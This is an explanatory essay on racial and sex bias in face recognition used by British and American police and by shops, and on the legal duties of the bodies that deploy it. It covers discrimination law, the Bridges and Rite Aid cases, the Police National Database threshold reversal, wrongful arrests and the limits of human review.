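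- The errors fall unevenly although the people responsible took reasonable care.

A supplier may test its product properly and find no gap in error rates between demographic groups. If NIST then publishes results showing a large gap, the supplier can no longer claim ignorance, even though its code hasn't changed.

An operator who knows that a face recognition system makes more errors for some groups may still be justified in using it. A charity looking for a missing child, for example, might reasonably accept many false matches, because a volunteer can discard them and a correct one could find the child. But the operator owes the people affected by the errors a reason for accepting them, which an operator who never looked for errors cannot give, and those people can ask whether the reason is good enough.

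### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It doesn't require ill will. A police force that used a looser match threshold for Black suspects than for white ones would be discriminating directly, and it generally couldn't justify this by pointing to the crimes it had solved.

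Indirect discrimination involves a practice that applies to everyone, such as a single threshold. The practice is unlawful if it puts people in one group at a particular disadvantage, puts the person complaining at that disadvantage, and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The person complaining does not have to show why the practice has this effect. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that they did not need to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, a Black woman whom the software repeatedly suggests as a match for someone else would not have to prove that a skewed training set caused the errors, which would be difficult because outsiders can seldom inspect the data.

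Public bodies also have an equality duty. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty governs how they make decisions, so a body that has properly considered an unequal effect may still go ahead.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

American lawyers call the corresponding ideas disparate treatment and disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could break the Civil Rights Act, even without intending to discriminate, by using a test that screened out Black workers and was unrelated to the job. Congress wrote this rule into employment law in 1991.

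Someone who accuses the police of racial discrimination usually relies on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) has required a discriminatory purpose. Knowing that a policy will harm a group does not by itself prove such a purpose, as *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) shows. Massachusetts gave military veterans preference for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. The legislature could foresee that this would disadvantage women, but the Court upheld the law because a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" an effect, not merely "in spite of" it. Under that test, a police department that knows its software falsely matches Black people more often, and uses it to catch more criminals, does not necessarily have a discriminatory purpose.

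Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which applies to bodies that receive federal money, once offered another way to challenge disparate impact. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private citizens could not sue on that basis under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate impact low priority in all their enforcement, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. Workers can still sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which an executive order cannot repeal, and a 2003 Illinois law allows claims against state and local government over unequal effects. But people harmed by an unintended accuracy gap in police software have few federal remedies for discrimination.

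| Rule | Must race or sex be the reason? | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (Britain) | Yes | Almost none for race |
| Indirect discrimination (Britain) | No | A proportionate means to a legitimate aim |
| Equality duty on public bodies (Britain) | No | Proper consideration before and during use |
| Equal protection (US) | Yes, as a purpose | Very strict test for race |
| Disparate impact (US, mainly jobs and housing) | No | A real need that no less discriminatory method would meet |

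### Bridges: a force that did not check

South Wales Police used live face recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, sued the force after the cameras scanned him twice, once at a protest. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019. The Court of Appeal partly reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) and held that the force had broken the equality duty, among other laws.

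The Court of Appeal had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it faulted the force for never taking reasonable steps to find out, as the Law Gazette reported. The supplier had declined to release details of its training set, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found the refusal understandable but said it did not excuse the force, because a public body cannot hand its duty over to a supplier. In the talk *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, concludes that public authorities cannot rely on a lack of evidence to meet the duty.

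The force had also argued that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not think this was enough, partly because, as courts have long known, people also make mistakes when identifying strangers.

According to Computer Weekly, the government later said that independent testing of the algorithms means forces now meet the duty. Testing does supply what South Wales Police lacked, but testing alone can hardly satisfy the duty, since a force could commission a test, learn that its software was biased and ignore the result.

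### Rite Aid: a shop that did not check

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it had suspected of theft. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more common in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. Some customers supposedly matched people whom staff had added to the system thousands of miles away. According to the FTC's advice to other businesses, the system also flagged one person more than 900 times in less than a week, in shops from coast to coast.

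EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) reports that Rite Aid never assessed its system for accuracy or bias. In December 2023, the company accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition. WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that the company disagreed with the allegations. Because it settled, no court tested them.

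The FTC called Rite Aid's conduct "reckless", according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023), but it did not have to prove discrimination. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that the case rested on an earlier settlement and on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair under that law if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. The FTC treated the extra risk to Black, Asian, Latino and female customers as something a careful company would have looked into.

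### The Police National Database: a force that knew

British police run around 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office upgraded the search software in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the department's own tests a year later found seven times as many correct matches as before. The tests also found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, so officials had some warning by 2022.

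The National Physical Laboratory's tests gave them much better evidence. News of its findings travelled slowly:

| Date | Who learned of the bias |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Home Office, from draft findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers |
| Late November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection |
| 4 December 2025 | The public |

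The policing minister Sarah Jones gave the two Home Office dates in *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. The ICO's deputy commissioner, in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

In September 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for a potential match, which significantly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

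At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number that produced any candidate from about 14,000 to 3,500. Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the lost candidates were the right person. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 removed all the measured false matches and lost only about 7% of the people the software should have found, so many of the lost candidates may have been wrong. But the laboratory used sharp photographs, and a strict threshold would lose more real culprits in blurred pictures, which get lower scores. The police could find out how many correct matches the higher threshold loses by repeating searches at both thresholds for solved cases in which they are sure of the culprit.

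The Home Office argues that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at the candidates, and an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms. The two must look for other evidence before acting, since a search result counts as intelligence, not evidence. Losing leads can also harm people, because a rapist the software fails to return may attack someone else. The police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

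Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal cast doubt on whether the police can get useful results without accepting its biases, and called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) were not reassured by the record of no wrongful arrests either. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, a statement by officials who hold English and Welsh forces to account, they said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

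By March 2026, there were reports that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors. In one case, which *The Guardian* reported that February, police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away. Lord Alton of Liverpool (2026), who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, wrote to the Home Secretary about the reports, asking how many such arrests there had been and whether anyone was keeping count.

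### Was the reversal discrimination?

The chiefs' decision to loosen the threshold does not look like direct discrimination. The same threshold applied to everyone, and they wanted more leads. It would be direct discrimination if they would have kept the stricter threshold had the extra false matches fallen on white men, since race would then have made them care less about the harm. Nothing in Wilding and Boffey's account shows this.

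A claim of indirect discrimination would be stronger. The lower threshold puts Black and Asian people and women in the database at greater risk of becoming suspects by mistake. A court would surely accept that solving crimes is a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about proportionality, particularly whether the police could have kept most of the useful leads with less discrimination. They could have tried a threshold in between. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. They could also have kept the lower threshold only for murders and rapes, or labelled low-scoring candidates as weak and required more evidence against them. None of these options appears in the published account, and the return to the old setting within a month left little time to try them.

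The police chiefs have a stronger defence under the equality duty than South Wales Police had. Their council helped the Home Office commission the laboratory's tests, and it compared the reduction in bias with the loss of leads in its documents. A court could find that this was due regard, or that a body that had really weighed the matter would have told the regulator.

Before September 2024, critics could accuse the chiefs of having the software tested too late. After October 2024, the chiefs had agreed to let other people bear the same errors in exchange for leads. Whether that trade-off was fair depends largely on how many of those leads were good and how well human reviewers catch the bad ones.

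### The reports of November 2026

The government had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. Its report came out in November 2026. Candelario (2026), writing for CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the main findings. UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches (searches with existing pictures rather than live cameras) in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match and made too few other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and they kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

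The missing records make it hard to say how many people the bias has harmed, since someone can become a suspect with no record of why. People can be falsely matched only if their photographs are in the gallery, so a police force that keeps a photograph it should have deleted exposes the person in it to a risk the law was meant to remove.

The government announced its own plans on 4 November. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new watchdog will oversee police use and be able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. Forces will have to use technology that has been independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. One legal code will cover the police and another private businesses such as shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will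 also cover other public bodies.

William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists unresolved questions, including how anyone will judge whether a use is necessary and proportionate, and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

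Compulsory testing would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police already had the test results. To prevent a repeat, the new code would need to specify who may lower a threshold after a test has found bias, what reasons they must record and whom they must tell. The same question will arise with Idemia's replacement software. The Home Office calls it "without bias", but the laboratory found equal results only within a range of thresholds, and Alton had asked in March whether forces would have to stay within that range.

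The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in operation during 2026. It now says forces can introduce it from 2027, more than two years after the police chiefs learned of the problem.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists' count of wrongful arrests linked to face recognition stood at nine or more in March 2026. Most of those arrested were Black, though the federation gives no exact share. In nearly every case it describes, the police had evidence in front of them that should have stopped the arrest, or had very little evidence at all:

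- Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault. The software had compared his picture with a grainy image of someone in a hood whose face was partly hidden, and the police had nothing else to corroborate the match.
- Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.
- Robert Williams, also in Detroit, was handcuffed in front of his daughters over a theft, on the strength of a poor surveillance picture.
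- A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She could not pay her bills and lost her home.

*The Washington Post* looked at eight cases in January 2025 and found that the police could have ruled out most of the suspects by ordinary means, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

The count of nine is a minimum, because a defendant may never learn that the case began with a face search, and someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail will not be counted. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests after face searches in the first five years they used the technology. The system would be working remarkably well if nine were the true national total, but errors are much harder to count than successes.

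We can't tell from the number of Black people among the nine how much of the harm is due to the software. Black people make up about 13% of Americans but roughly a quarter of those the police arrest, so they are overrepresented in mugshot galleries and probably among the people police search for. Even unbiased software would therefore falsely match them more often. Biased software adds to these false matches, and a detective who is quicker to believe that a Black man is guilty is more likely to act on one.

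### Why human review may not catch the errors

Human review is the main safeguard in both countries. It would be a good one if reviewers' mistakes were unrelated to the software's, but there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

The software sends reviewers its hardest cases, because a false candidate from the Police National Database is the stranger who looks most like the suspect among millions of people. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues gave participants lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large passport photo database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specially trained facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the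 software is now often better at the task than people, so it is unclear why a person should be able to correct it.

Reviewers also know what the software has suggested. John Howard and colleagues found in 2020 that people rated two faces as more alike when told that an algorithm had matched the faces. Reviewers have an own-race bias too, so if most are white, they will tend to have more trouble telling Black strangers apart, as the software does.

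Even a good review leaves the inequality in place. Take the laboratory's false positive rates at a threshold of 0.8, and suppose that reviewers reject 90% of the false candidates in every group:

| | Black people | White people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False candidates per 1,000 searches | 55 | 0.4 | about 137 |
| Left after review that rejects 90% | 5.5 | 0.04 | about 137 |
| Left if reviewers reject 80% for Black people, 90% for white people | 11 | 0.04 | about 275 |

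The review prevents most of the harm, but the people still harmed come almost entirely from one group. By the inspectorate's figures, about 215,600 searches a year return a possible match, so even a low error rate matters. If reviewers wrongly confirmed a stranger in one in a thousand of these searches, they would send investigators after the wrong person about 216 times a year.

Investigators can make things worse by confirming a face match with another face match. When a detective puts the software's candidate in a line-up, the witness sees somebody chosen for looking like the culprit and may well pick that person. The detective then has two pieces of evidence, both based on resemblance. Some officers have also made suggestive remarks to witnesses, according to the federation. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint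 or a receipt.

Under a settlement that Williams reached with Detroit in 2024, the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a result followed directly by a line-up. This rule places little burden on police and works no matter which group the software identifies least accurately.

### The objection to inclusion

Some critics do not want the software to get better at recognising minorities. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people have no reason to help build a tool that the police will use to watch them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous even if it is fully accurate, a view Guariglia (2025) restates in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

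Making a training set more representative can burden the people it left out, even when the product is harmless. In 2018 *Foreign Policy* reported a deal under which the Chinese company CloudWalk would supply face recognition to Zimbabwe's government and receive images of Zimbabwean faces to improve its software on dark skin. The deal would make the company's training set more varied, but it would also help a government with a record of persecuting its opponents to find them. A year later, contractors working for Google reportedly paid homeless Black people in Atlanta a few dollars each for face scans, so that its phones would recognise dark skin better.

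Poor recognition is an unreliable form of protection. A missed match can keep someone hidden from the police, but minorities suffer most from false matches, which send the police to someone they weren't looking for. If these errors are left alone, the police will still run the software on whichever groups they choose, but more of the people they stop will be the wrong ones. Reducing false matches need not make people easier to watch, because a stricter match threshold also makes everyone a little harder to find.

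Members of minorities are also travellers, phone owners and victims of crime. A Black woman whose phone unlocks for strangers gains from better software and loses nothing, and so does a family when the police use it to find their missing child.

Guariglia's objection is to surveillance, and it would remain even if every group had the same error rate. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live cameras by March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science research office, and the government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, has said that the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory", according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. If Basu is right, that removes one objection to putting a van outside a mosque or a protest, but someone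 still has to justify putting it there.
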